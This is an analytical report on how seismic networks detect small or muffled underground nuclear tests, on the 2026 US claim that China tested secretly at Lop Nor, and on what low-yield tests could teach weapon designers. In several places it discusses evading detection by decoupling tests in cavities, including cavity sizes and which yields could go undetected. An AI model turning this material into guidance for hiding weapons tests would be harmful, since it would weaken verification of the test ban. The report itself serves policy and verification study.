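Waveform cross-correlation uses the recording of a known event as a template to find weak signals. The analyst slides the template along new data and calculates at each moment how closely the two match. Two events at nearly the same place produce nearly the same pattern of waves, so a small one can match the template even when noise hides it. In 2002 the Academy's panel called the technique specialised and little used, but thought it might become the method of choice for very small events within decades.

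The use of cross-correlation has since spread. In trials at the CTBTO's data centre, analysts who started from a list of events found by cross-correlation added 50 to 100 percent more events to the official bulletin, according to Kitov. He has also tried adding random noise to the data to break up regular noise that resembles the template. For an earthquake off Japan in March 2022, recorded at an Australian array, the right amount of added noise raised the detection score from about 42 to 55. The method could still find the signal when the added noise was ten times stronger than the signal.

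These results are for earthquakes, and none gives a new threshold in tons. Cross-correlation works best where an archive of earlier events exists, as at a test site or an active mine. A state that dug a cavity in a quiet region would test where seismologists have no template. Computer-generated templates may fill part of that gap, since Kitov reports that they are almost as effective as real ones. Their quality depends, however, on how well seismologists know the local rock and whether they have guessed the type of source correctly.

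Statistical classifiers help identify which seismic events are explosions. In 2024, Mark Hoggard of the Australian National University and colleagues, working with Los Alamos, published a classifier based on the pattern of rock movement at the source, which seismologists reconstruct from recordings. The Debrief (2024) reported that it correctly classified 99 percent of 140 known American explosions, compared with 82 percent for earlier methods. The method needs no new instruments and is fast enough for continuous monitoring.

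The 99 percent figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would work on tests of a few hundred tons. The United States carried out most of its explosions in Nevada, where the seismic record is unusually thorough, and reconstructing the source needs clear recordings, which a very small event may not provide. A useful classifier must also rarely mistake an earthquake for an explosion. About 210 events above mb 3 occur worldwide each day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about two false alarms a day, each needing further study. The Debrief wrongly claimed that a 100 kt North Korean test had gone unnoticed until the country announced it. The IMS detected all six of North Korea's tests.

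### Checks against real events

North Korea has conducted the only declared nuclear tests of this century. The IMS detected the smallest, in October 2006, while it was still under construction. The Warramunga station in northern Australia clearly recorded the largest, in September 2017, from about 7,000 km away, according to Zimo's *Australski stručnjak upozorava svijet*, which relays an article by the station's director, Hrvoje Tkalčić. Warramunga has 24 seismometers and eight infrasound sensors spread over 20 km of savannah, and it detected all six tests.

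North Korea's tests were an easy case for the network. The country lies on old rock that transmits seismic waves well, nobody has shown that it muffled any of the explosions, and it announced each one. A test that the network missed and no state announced would not appear in the tally. A perfect record on declared tests therefore cannot show how many undeclared ones the network would detect.

Semipalatinsk is a rare case in which missed tests can be counted. Distant stations missed 26 of the roughly 340 underground tests now known to have taken place there, or about 8 percent. That is a fair measure of how teleseismic monitoring performed during the Cold War.

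On 13 May 1998, two days after a large test that more than 60 stations recorded, the Indian government announced two more tests, both below 1 kt. The regional stations that had received strong signals on 11 May recorded nothing on the 13th. According to the National Academy of Sciences, any signal from the later tests must have been at least 500 times smaller than that of the first. Either the announced tests were extremely small or they did not take place, and the seismic data cannot show which.

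Seismologists have watched the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, most closely. On 31 December 1992 they recorded an event there of about mb 2.5. With the Council's constant of 4.30 for this site and a slope of 1.0, that magnitude corresponds to a coupled explosion of about 16 tons. The instruments detected the event easily, but seismologists needed several months to establish that it was a very small earthquake. After a larger earthquake under the nearby Kara Sea in August 1997, they used cross-correlation to find aftershocks they could not have seen directly.

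NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that recorded the Swedish cavity explosions, monitors Novaya Zemlya by calculating the largest event that could have occurred there unnoticed at each moment. It adds data from several stations, with delays matched to waves from the test site. The calculated limit is usually below mb 2.5. On quiet days it is near mb 2, which the Academy's panel equated with less than 10 tons, but an earthquake elsewhere in the region can raise it above 2.5. The method works well because Novaya Zemlya has few earthquakes. In a region with more of them, the limit would be higher and less steady.

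Chemical explosions of known size provide a more direct check. In the 1980s, under an agreement between the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Soviet engineers set off a 10-ton charge near Semipalatinsk. A station 255 km away recorded it clearly, even though waves from a large earthquake south of New Zealand arrived during the recording. The American tunnel shot of 2023, which was slightly larger, was also detectable at about that distance. Both charges were coupled. At low frequencies, a fully decoupled 700-ton test would produce the same signal as a coupled 10-ton explosion, so a station that close would have a good chance of recording it. However, few states would allow a foreign station within 255 km of a secret cavity.

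### Why the threshold differs between places and networks

The same network has different detection thresholds in different places, partly because of the rock. A magnitude of 3.4 corresponds to about 90 tons in stable rock and 220 tons in Iran or much of Turkey. The rock immediately around the device also matters. According to the National Academy of Sciences, an explosion in soft rock might need ten or more times the yield of one in hard rock to produce the same magnitude, while an explosion in water or clay might need only a tenth of the hard-rock yield. For example, the formula for stable hard rock would put the 300-ton Soviet explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine at only about 70 tons, based on its magnitude.

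The uneven distribution of stations is another reason. Of the IMS arrays that Kitov counts, 26 are in Europe and Asia and only one is in Africa. Seismic coverage is least sensitive over the southern oceans, where underwater microphones make up for much of the weakness.

The published IMS thresholds also leave out the 120 auxiliary stations, because the data centre does not search their recordings for new events. The Academy's panel calculated that searching them continuously would lower the threshold by about 0.25 magnitude units across Europe, Asia and North Africa, and by 0.5 in some places. In Iran it would fall from about mb 3.25 to 2.75, or from about 160 tons to 50 using the constant for Nevada-type rock. The stations already record continuously and have satellite links, so the panel considered this the cheapest improvement available. But it would add to the work of identification.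 Even in the prototype system, 40 percent or more of the signals on a given day belonged to no event that analysts could locate.

National networks can detect smaller tests than the IMS because they can concentrate on particular countries. The US Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American system, focuses on countries of concern to the US government and can add satellites and air-sampling aircraft. It also receives the IMS data, and the two systems share 22 seismic stations. The National Research Council judged the American system superior to the IMS but gave its performance only in a classified version of the 2012 report. The public figures of 20 tons for regional monitoring and 5 tons at test sites are the best available guide. A single well-placed IMS station can also record events far below the network's threshold. Landay's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese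 nuclear test* describes a magnitude 2.75 event that a station in Kazakhstan recorded from about 720 km away in June 2020.

Greater sensitivity has a political drawback when it depends on secret data, because a government that accuses another may be unable to publish its evidence. Every member state can examine the IMS data, and the Council valued the IMS partly for that reason, as a common basis for discussing suspected violations. The Council added that at the lowest yields, proving that an event was nuclear would probably take radioactive debris or an on-site inspection.

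### Why 500 tons does not become 35 kilotons

Multiplying the detection threshold by the decoupling factor can overstate the yield a state could hide. If the IMS detects coupled explosions of 500 tons, and a cavity can make the signal 70 times smaller, the calculation gives 35 kt, more than twice the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. In 2002 the Academy's panel considered a lower figure of 7 kt, from 100 tons times 70, and called it "not plausible". It also rejected claims that a state could hide 20 or even 50 kt. Even with a factor of 70, these would look like coupled explosions of about 290 and 710 tons, far above the threshold the panel had calculated for most of Europe and Asia.

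The multiplication gives an upper limit based on the seismic signal alone, and it assumes that the tester has a cavity large enough for full decoupling at that yield. The Council gives a radius of 25 metres for 1 kt in salt, so a 35 kt test would need a sphere about 160 metres across. Its volume would be eleven times that of the cavity at Azgir, which a 64 kt explosion created. By the Council's rule of thumb for salt, creating the larger cavity with a nuclear explosion would take roughly 500 to 700 kt.

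A smaller cavity would muffle the signal much less. The overdriven 1976 Azgir explosion, with a yield of 8 to 10 kt, produced a signal equal to that of a coupled explosion of about 640 tons, which is above even the 500-ton threshold.

The largest test that a state could hide is therefore set by what the network would miss or by what the available cavity can muffle, whichever is smaller. The products below, in kilotons, show only the network's limit. The factor of 70 is for a large enough cavity in salt. In hard rock, the Council's view is that a monitor should assume a factor of at most 40 and a tester should count on 10 to 20.

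| Threshold for coupled explosions | Times 70 | Times 40 | Times 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tons, IMS worldwide (2026) | 35 | 20 | 5 to 10 |
| 220 tons, IMS in Nevada-type rock in Asia (2012) | 15 | 9 | 2 to 4 |
| 90 tons, IMS in stable rock in Asia (2012) | 6 | 4 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| 20 tons, regional monitoring (2012) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Engineers and geologists who disagree about cavities mostly disagree about yields between 1 and 10 kt. If the detection threshold is 500 tons, the network would miss decoupled tests in salt throughout that range, and only the size of the cavity would limit what a state could hide. If the threshold is 20 tons, the network would record most tests for which a state could plausibly build a cavity.

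A 5 kt test in a properly sized salt cavity would look like a coupled explosion of about 70 tons. The IMS as the Council measured it might well miss that, but regional stations with a 20-ton threshold should detect it. The Academy's limit of 1 or 2 kt came from the panel's judgment of how likely a tester was to overcome every obstacle at once, rather than from multiplying the detection threshold by the decoupling factor or from better instruments alone. Those obstacles included the national networks, the many stations that monitor earthquakes, and leaks of radioactive gas, which depend on the true yield even when a cavity muffles the shock. The panel acknowledged that specialists had found it hard to agree on a single maximum.

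The usual definition of the threshold also favours the monitor, because a network with a 90 percent chance of detecting an explosion at its threshold still has a substantial chance of detecting a somewhat smaller one. A state that wanted a 90 percent chance of escaping detection would have to choose a yield that the network has only a 10 percent chance of detecting, which would reduce every product in the table.

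## Disputed events: alleged hidden tests and what the records could show

In February 2026, the United States accused China of muffling a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 at Lop Nor, its test site in Xinjiang. The seismic evidence American officials cited comes from one station, and the event it recorded was far too small for the IMS to identify. American officials have made similar accusations before, and seismologists have since settled several of those cases.

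### Earlier accusations

According to Sykes, the American intelligence official Lawrence Turnbull listed two Soviet nuclear explosions on a slide headed "Known Evasively Conducted Nuclear Explosions in Mines". Soviet engineers set off the first, on the Kola Peninsula in 1972, to break up ore, and the second, in Ukraine in 1979, to suppress methane in a coal mine. Neither was a decoupled test. The formula for stable rock predicts a magnitude of about 4.7 for the 2.1 kt Kola explosion, close to the 4.6 that stations measured.

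The Ukrainian explosion produced waves nearly six times weaker than the same formula predicts for 0.3 kt, a difference the National Research Council attributed to soft rock. The explosion was not publicly known until the New York Times reported it in 1992. The signal's timing in Norwegian records matched the newspaper's account of an explosion at noon.

In August 1997, the United States accused Russia of a nuclear test that had not taken place. Sykes reconstructed the episode from press reports and public seismic data. On 14 August, the United States observed activity at Russia's test site on Novaya Zemlya, where Russia was carrying out a subcritical experiment. Two days later, seismometers recorded a small event in the region. The US government first located it using only two stations, both in southern Scandinavia, and someone entered the position of an old nuclear test as the position of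 the new event. On 18 August, the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably conducted a nuclear test, and the State Department summoned the Russian ambassador.

The IMS data centre had placed the event well offshore, under the Kara Sea, within hours. Over the next few weeks, seismologists in the United States, Norway, France and Britain identified it as a small earthquake. In November the CIA conceded that the event was almost certainly unconnected with the test site and was not nuclear, but maintained that experts could not tell whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Sykes replied that a chemical explosion at sea would have left a large peak in the frequency spectrum, and that the records had none. Sykes was campaigning for the treaty when he wrote this, but the CIA's press release confirms the main retraction.

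If the Kara Sea event had been a coupled explosion, its yield would have been about 50 tons. According to Sykes, American officials had also voiced suspicions about events near Novaya Zemlya in 1986, 1992, 1995 and 1996, all of which he considered small earthquakes. This record is a reason to be cautious about any accusation that rests on a small signal near a test site. It is less useful for estimating how often states have cheated, because it would not include a successful hidden test.

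### The claims of February 2026

American suspicions of China predate 2026. PISM, a Polish foreign-policy institute, recounts in *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* that in 2019 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency said China was preparing a low-yield test at Lop Nor. It adds that the State Department complained in its 2020 arms control report that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to data from its seismic sensors.

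On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, made a much more specific accusation at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. He said that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests and was preparing others "with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (Michigan Public, 2026). A longer extract in New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* includes his statement that the Chinese military had used decoupling because it knew that the tests broke China's commitments. He gave one date, 22 June 2020, but no yield for that event. Later accounts often apply the figure of hundreds of tons to it, though he was describing the tests in preparation.

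Eleven days later, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented the seismic evidence at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. He said that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 km from Lop Nor, measured an event of magnitude 2.75. He called it "a singular explosion" and said the data fitted neither an earthquake nor mining blasts, according to Landay. He declined to estimate the yield or to tell a reporter whether he had intelligence beyond the seismic readings, according to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*.

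On the day of DiNanno's speech, CTBTO head Robert Floyd responded that the IMS had detected no event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. After Yeaw spoke, Floyd added that the network had detected two very small events at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart, and that these data alone were not enough to assess their cause with confidence (CTBTO).

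Shigeru Osugi of the Japan Institute of International Affairs could not explain why the CTBTO first denied a suspicious event and then reported two events of unknown cause. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, suggests that American officials may have been in touch with the organisation between the two statements. Both statements can be true, because a signal may be too weak to show the characteristics of any type of source. But the first could easily lead readers to think that the CTBTO had ruled out a test, which its data did not allow it to do.

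Ben Dando, who heads seismology and verification at NORSAR, told NPR that the ratio of the different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. However, the signal was weak and came from a single station, so a natural event was still possible, and he could neither confirm nor deny a test.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. The Chinese embassy in Washington described it as political manipulation, according to NDTV's *12 Seconds Apart*. President Trump had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries in October 2025, so the United States had a motive for making the claim. That does not make the claim false, and China would probably have denied it whether or not it had tested.

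In March, the Washington Post reported that American intelligence agencies believed China had conducted a series of very-low-yield tests at Lop Nor in recent years, according to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. In August, the German foreign and security policy institute SWP published the longest later analysis, *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026). It judges the seismic evidence inconclusive but advises the German government to take the possibility of a violation seriously, partly because Beijing has offered no convincing alternative explanation.

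### What yield a magnitude of 2.75 implies

Press reports of Yeaw's speech do not name the magnitude scale, and SWP refers to the Richter scale. Assuming that 2.75 is a body-wave magnitude (mb), the formulas for coupled explosions give a yield between 5 and 50 tons, depending on the rock and the magnitude-yield slope.

A muffled explosion of magnitude 2.75 has the same yield as a coupled explosion whose magnitude is 2.75 plus the logarithm of the decoupling factor. Yields are in tons.

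| Rock and slope | Coupled | Factor 10 (mb 3.75) | Factor 40 (mb 4.35) | Factor 70 (mb 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rock, slope 0.75 | 5 | 120 | 740 | 1,600 |
| Stable rock, slope 1.0 | 20 | 200 | 800 | 1,400 |
| Nevada-type rock, slope 0.75 | 18 | 400 | 2,500 | 5,300 |
| Nevada-type rock, slope 1.0 | 50 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,500 |

The first two rows are probably the better guide to Lop Nor, since the National Research Council counts the area around the Chinese test site among those that transmit high-frequency waves well. Osugi reports NORSAR's own estimate as 3 to 15 tonnes for an unmuffled explosion. Dando suggested perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons to a kiloton if China had used a large cavity.

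The last column is the least likely to apply, because the factor of 70 comes from salt. *Geology of the Chinese nuclear test site near Lop Nor* (1994), by the US Geological Survey, places the underground site in the Kuruktag and Kyzyltag mountains, and past Chinese tests there were in granite or other rock, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Joseph Rodgers and Joseph Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, nevertheless call the site suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. They seem to confuse salt on the surface of a lake bed with the thick underground deposits that a cavity needs. The Council found no such deposits at Lop Nor.

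In stable hard rock, a decoupling factor of 10 to 40 gives a yield of 120 to 800 tons. That is consistent with the "hundreds of tons" in DiNanno's speech, if he was referring to the 2020 event. Scaling from Murphy's figure of a 25-metre radius for 1 kt, a fully decoupled 200-ton test at a depth of about a kilometre would need a chamber nearly 30 metres across, and an 800-ton test would need one about 46 metres across. The smaller chamber is well within ordinary mining practice.

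However, this agreement only weakly supports the accusation. If the decoupling factor is unknown, a magnitude of 2.75 could come from a yield anywhere from 5 tons to several kilotons, so almost any claimed yield would fit.

SWP starts from a coupled yield of 10 tons, which it attributes to the State Department, and multiplies by 20 to 40 to allow for muffling, which gives "at least" 200 to 400 tons. It argues that such a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, because the chemical explosions in lawful weapons experiments are smaller. But this assumes the explosion was muffled, which is part of what SWP needs to show. Without muffling, about 10 tons of chemical explosive fired at once would produce the same signal, and American scientists set off more than that in a Nevada tunnel in 2023. "At least" is also wrong, because a factor of 40 is the Council's upper limit for hard rock.

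### What a single station can establish

A single seismic array can detect an event and show roughly when it happened. It can also estimate the direction and, from the delay between the P and S waves, the distance. At 720 km, a direction error of one degree shifts the estimated position sideways by about 13 km.

An undisputed test gives an idea of how large such errors can be. Fyen and Ringdal (1993) listed the directions that six arrays, most of them in northern Europe, automatically calculated for the Chinese test of 5 October 1993, which had a magnitude of about 5.9. Five were off by 0.9 to 2.9 degrees and one by nearly 15. At the distance of the Kazakh station, the smaller errors would amount to 11 to 36 km and the largest to about 190 km. Analysts can correct some of this error with records of earlier events from the same place. But the 1993 signals were very strong, and noise disturbs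 weak signals more.

The positions that the CTBTO published for the two events of 2020 are about 100 and 120 km from the catalogue position of the 1993 test, and about 59 km from each other. NORSAR pointed out that the exact location could not be fixed from one station, so these positions are not reliable enough to conclude that both events were outside the part of the test site where China tested in 1993, or that they came from different cavities. For the same reason, the published data do not seem able to support SWP's statement that the epicentre lay beneath the test site. SWP adds that national monitoring stations also recorded the event. Their readings could help to locate it, but SWP does not name the stations or give the readings.

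The 12-second interval is the strangest feature of the record. Yeaw spoke of a single explosion, while SWP describes two distinguishable explosions, then suggests that the second signal came from the cavity collapsing after the first. A collapse is physically possible and would explain the two signals, but it fits poorly with strong muffling, which depends on the cavity wall springing back undamaged. If the cavity collapsed 12 seconds after the shot, either its roof was weak or the explosion had cracked its wall, and a cracked wall would probably have made the decoupling factor low. Two small earthquakes in quick succession, or two blasts in a mine, would also produce a pair of signals.

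Comparing P and S waves at high frequency could distinguish an earthquake from an explosion, and Dando's remark about the wave ratio shows that analysts could measure something useful. The result is not decisive, for three reasons. An earthquake sends out P and S waves unevenly, so a station in the wrong direction may record little S-wave energy, and the earthquake can look like an explosion. The S waves of an event 720 km away arrive more than a minute after the P waves, so the waves of two events 12 seconds apart overlap. Finally, depth is hard to determine from a single station, and a better depth estimate might have ruled out an explosion.

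Lop Nor is also harder to judge than Novaya Zemlya, where earthquakes are rare. A map in the seismologist Lori Dengler's *A Nuclear Test in China, Maybe* (2026) shows ten Chinese nuclear tests from 1990 to 1996 and the natural earthquakes of that decade in the surrounding region. Because of these background earthquakes, an unexplained magnitude 2.75 event is less remarkable there than it would be in the Russian Arctic.

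A larger event at Lop Nor shows how much more seismologists can learn from good records. On 27 February 2022, they detected an event of mb 4.8 close to the test site. In stable rock, a coupled explosion of that magnitude would have a yield of about 3 kt. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared its waveforms, from stations at several distances across Central Asia, with those of past events, and found them more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of Chinese nuclear tests. The ground motion was about 110 times larger than in the event of June 2020, for which a similar comparison would have to rely on the archive of one station, where the signal barely rises above the noise.

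### Searches for other evidence

Ivan Kitov, who has worked on cross-correlation for the CTBTO's data centre, went back to the IMS recordings after DiNanno's speech. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) covers about 580,000 square kilometres around Lop Nor. Kitov knew the date of the alleged test but not the hour or the time zone, so he searched three days, from 21 to 23 June. His templates were 76 earlier events from the CTBTO's reviewed bulletin, which lists events its analysts have checked.

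The search found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00, and only one between midnight and 06:00, so Kitov attributed most to mining and other industry. The alleged test falls within the busy hours if his times are in UTC, as the bulletin's are. His paper maps the 30 events without listing their times, so a reader cannot tell whether any of them matches the alleged test at 09:18. A computer detected the events, and no analyst had reviewed them.

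The official bulletin lists only one event in the area for those three days. It occurred at 10:38 UTC on 22 June, 80 minutes after the alleged test, with a magnitude of 3.87. The US Geological Survey gave it a magnitude of 4.1 and a depth of about 10 km, and Rodgers and Bermudez placed it about 200 km from the test site. Kitov considered it too strong to be mistaken for a hidden test.

The absence of the 09:18 events from the bulletin means little, because Kitov estimates that the bulletin is complete only above about mb 4.0 in this part of Asia. An mb 2.75 event has an amplitude about 18 times smaller than an mb 4.0 event. His figure is higher than the mb 3.4 detection threshold that the National Research Council reported for Asia, perhaps partly because his catalogue goes back to 2003, when the network had fewer stations. If 4.0 is still right, a coupled (unmuffled) test of about 250 to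 350 tons in stable rock at Lop Nor could be missing from the bulletin.

Cross-correlation could not have closed the gap on its own. Kitov says it lowers the threshold by an order of magnitude, which would bring mb 4.0 down to about 3.0 if he means amplitude. The method can also find only events near its templates, within several kilometres for a station at regional distance. If each of the 76 templates covers a circle with a radius of 5 km, together they cover about 1 percent of the area. For distant stations, the separation can be tens of kilometres, but those stations are the least likely to record so small an event. Failing to find a test this way would therefore not show that none took place.

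Kitov doubts that a tester could hide an explosion in hard rock, because vaporised material would seep out through cracks and reveal it. He recommends searching salt deposits instead. He also writes that the Soviet Union concealed its 1976 cavity test at Azgir from foreign seismometers, but stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

Osugi notes that no one has announced detecting radioactive gas or particles from June 2020. Such a detection would be the only direct evidence of a nuclear explosion. The lack of one counts somewhat against a test in fractured rock, but an explosion of a few hundred tons produces little xenon, and a good seal may hold most of it back.

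Satellite images have not helped much either. Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern tunnel area at Lop Nor from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But their images covered only two dates and one part of a very large site, and a test deep in a tunnel might leave nothing visible from above. SWP reports that other analysts have found new roads, power lines, explosives stores and tunnels from 2020 to 2024. Lawful subcritical experiments also need tunnels, and SWP points out that similar building has taken place at the American and Russian test sites.

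### What could settle the case

The United States could release more information, though SWP accepts that the government may be protecting intelligence sources. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association argued that Washington should take any credible evidence to the test-ban organisation and open technical talks with China and Russia, according to StratNews Global. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) linked the Nevada cavity explosion of September 2026 to the allegation against China. The explosion may narrow the range of plausible decoupling factors, but it cannot show what happened at Lop Nor in 2020.

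If the treaty were in force, Osugi writes, the United States could ask China for clarification, directly or through the CTBTO, and then request an inspection. China could also announce its large chemical explosions in advance, but the treaty's voluntary notices are for blasts above 300 tonnes, far more than a coupled explosion of magnitude 2.75 would need. Inspectors may search 1,000 square kilometres, a circle with a radius of about 18 km, but the two published positions are 59 km apart. Without a better location, they could easily search the wrong mountains. Any radioactive xenon from June 2020 decayed long ago, so a team that went now would have to find the cavity or the longer-lived debris inside it.

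## Weapons assessments: what a state gains from a test small enough to miss

How much it matters whether China tested in June 2020 depends partly on what weapon designers could learn from an explosion of a few hundred tons. Two panels have studied this question for the US government. After the Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999, the retired general John Shalikashvili, who led the Clinton administration's review of the treaty, asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the technical issues, as Pierce Corden recounts in an American Physical Society newsletter. The resulting panel, which reported in 2002, included three former directors of US weapons laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*. The National Research Council reviewed the same issues in 2012.

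Both panels concluded that the tests a state could hide would add little to the threats the United States already faces, but their reports also contain some of the best evidence for the opposite view.

### What each yield is good for

The table, condensed from the National Research Council's version, lists what a state could plausibly achieve, not what any state has done. Experienced states can also do everything in the column for newcomers.

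| Yield | Could the test stay hidden? | State with little test experience | State with long test experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chain reaction (lawful under the CTBT) | Not a violation | Study materials, develop simple and heavy fission weapons | Gain limited insight into advanced fission weapons |
| Below 1 ton | Probably | Gain practice in weapons physics | Run safety tests, settle some questions about existing weapons |
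| 1 to 100 tons | Possibly, depending on the place | Run safety tests, work on simple fission weapons | Develop weapons with yields well below 1 kt |
| 100 tons to 1 kt | Less likely, and only with evasion | Improve fission weapons, gain confidence in some small ones | Prove compact weapons of up to 1 kt, check computer models |
| 1 to 10 kt | Unlikely | Begin work on advanced fission weapons | Develop and fully test some low-yield thermonuclear weapons |
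| Above 10 kt | No | Eventually develop thermonuclear weapons | Develop new strategic weapons |

The safety tests in the table check that a weapon would produce almost no nuclear yield if its chemical explosive went off by accident. The American standard allows a yield equivalent to 2 kg (about four pounds) of explosive. A state building its first weapons might not care about this kind of safety.

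The National Academy of Sciences drew up a similar table in 2002 but expected more from the smallest tests. It thought an experienced state could validate a weapon with a yield of about 10 tons using only tests below 100 kg, though doing so would take a lot of nuclear material. Ten years later the Council could not identify "any significant advantage" from testing below 1 ton. It probably meant an advantage large enough to affect American security, since its own table lists validating some designs among the possible uses of such tests.

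A state new to nuclear weapons can build its first one without a nuclear test. The United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa made six weapons of the same general type without a test. Such weapons are heavy, which limits how a state can deliver them. A newcomer would gain most from tests above 1 kt, which would help it develop lighter and far more powerful weapons, but neither panel thought a newcomer could hide tests that large. Smaller tests would also be hard for a newcomer, because producing a very low yield takes considerable design skill, and a device that exceeded its planned yield could reveal the test.

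Experienced states gain most from tests below 1 kt. They have the instruments and earlier data to interpret a tiny explosion, and they know how to contain one. China falls between the experienced and inexperienced states. It had tested 45 times when it stopped in 1996, compared with 715 times for the Soviet Union and more than 1,000 for the United States, so another test would probably teach its designers more than it would teach American or Russian designers.

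Most purposes also need several tests, which raises the risk of exposure. According to the Council, a 90 percent chance of escaping detection on one test becomes 81 percent over two and 73 percent over three. By the same arithmetic, it falls to 53 percent over six. To raise the chance on a single test from 10 percent to 90 percent, a tester has to cut the yield by a factor of about three.

This calculation assumes that each test's chance of detection is independent of the others. If a tester uses the same site and the network is equally weak there every time, several misses in a row are more likely than calculated. But if analysts recognised one test, they could use it as a template to search old records for the others. Some purposes, such as confirming a repair to an existing warhead or checking a design obtained from another country, need only one test.

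### Experiments with almost no yield

The treaty permits subcritical experiments, in which scientists use chemical explosives to shock a small amount of plutonium or uranium and study how it behaves under extreme pressure. The United States runs them in tunnels at its former test site in Nevada.

A hydronuclear experiment goes slightly further, starting a chain reaction that releases very little energy. The American definition limits the nuclear yield to 2 kg of TNT equivalent, and the Russian one to 100 kg. Another definition covers any test whose nuclear yield does not exceed the energy of the chemical explosive in the device.

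The United States ran 46 hydronuclear experiments during the 1958 to 1961 testing moratorium to settle safety problems in weapons already in production. The largest released as much energy as about five grams of explosive. President Eisenhower had ruled that the experiments were not weapon tests. The Soviet Union ran about 90, as a more regular part of its weapons programme. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, left experiments below 1 ton out of the official catalogue of Soviet tests because he classed them as laboratory work. A Chinese weapons official told two members of the Council's committee that China does not conduct hydronuclear tests.

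Seismic networks cannot detect these experiments, and a tester needs no cavity to hide them. If the formula for stable rock holds at such low yields, a coupled explosion of 100 kg would measure about mb 0.5. Its signal would have about 1/35 the amplitude of the mb 2 event that NORSAR can rule out at Novaya Zemlya on a quiet day. A 2 kg explosion would have a magnitude below zero. The device's own chemical explosive would also contribute to any signal. A strong vessel can contain the whole experiment. The Council thought even monitors stationed at the site might struggle to tell a hydronuclear test from a subcritical one.

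### Does every state read the ban as zero?

The treaty forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The US State Department's analysis says the ban covers explosions, "not all activities involving a release of nuclear energy", so reactors and laboratory fusion experiments remain lawful. In 2011 the department published a fact sheet of public statements by the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), and concluded that all parties to the negotiations had understood the ban to cover weapon test explosions of any yield. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) says the treaty bans any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction, and reports that all five powers accept this. On that reading, even the smallest hydronuclear test violates the treaty.

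The five also declared in September 2016 that a nuclear test explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose, and the UN Security Council took note of this in a resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026). This supports the view that signatories must not test even before the treaty enters into force, but it does not settle what counts as a nuclear explosion.

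The doubt mainly concerns Russia. The Council reported in 2012 that there was some dispute over whether Russia considered tests of up to 100 kg lawful, although the State Department regarded the matter as closed. Russia might accept a zero-yield ban in public and break it, or it might sincerely consider some tests lawful that the United States does not. Outsiders could not tell which by watching the test site, because they cannot tell whether the tests take place at all.

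### The accusations against Russia

In 2019 the United States accused Russia of having resumed nuclear tests. Russia categorically denied it, according to *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests*, a report by the state news agency TASS. TASS adds that the CTBTO confirmed Russia's compliance, but for tests this small the CTBTO could at most report that its monitoring network had detected nothing.

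The United States repeated the accusation against Russia in February 2026, in the speech in which Thomas DiNanno accused China. He said the annual American compliance report had found that Russia conducted "supercritical nuclear weapons tests", according to *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026). In a supercritical test a chain reaction grows, so the term could cover any yield from a few grams upward. Kurdistan24's *U.S. Alleges China Conducted Secret Nuclear Test as Arms-Control Pact Expires*, citing the Washington Post, reported that DiNanno offered no further evidence. Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw said that Russia and China were both "conducting the tests again".

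The claim has some circumstantial support. Public statements in Russia point to an average of perhaps six weapons-related experiments a year at Novaya Zemlya. Russian officials call these experiments non-explosive, but the Council thought it conceivable that some had yields below 1 ton. The seismic record sets an upper limit, because monitors can detect coupled explosions of 5 to 15 tons there. The record is consistent with both Russia's denial and years of hydronuclear testing.

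### The case that small tests matter

Treaty sceptics argue that an unverifiable ban restrains only the states that obey it. Yeaw called the treaty "basically a fig leaf" because no one can detect ultra-low-yield tests. DiNanno argued that the moratorium had held back only the United States and so helped China expand its arsenal. Fox News' *US nuclear testing debate reignites after State Dept alleges China nuclear test* reports that even a small underground explosion can produce valuable weapons data and still be hard to detect.

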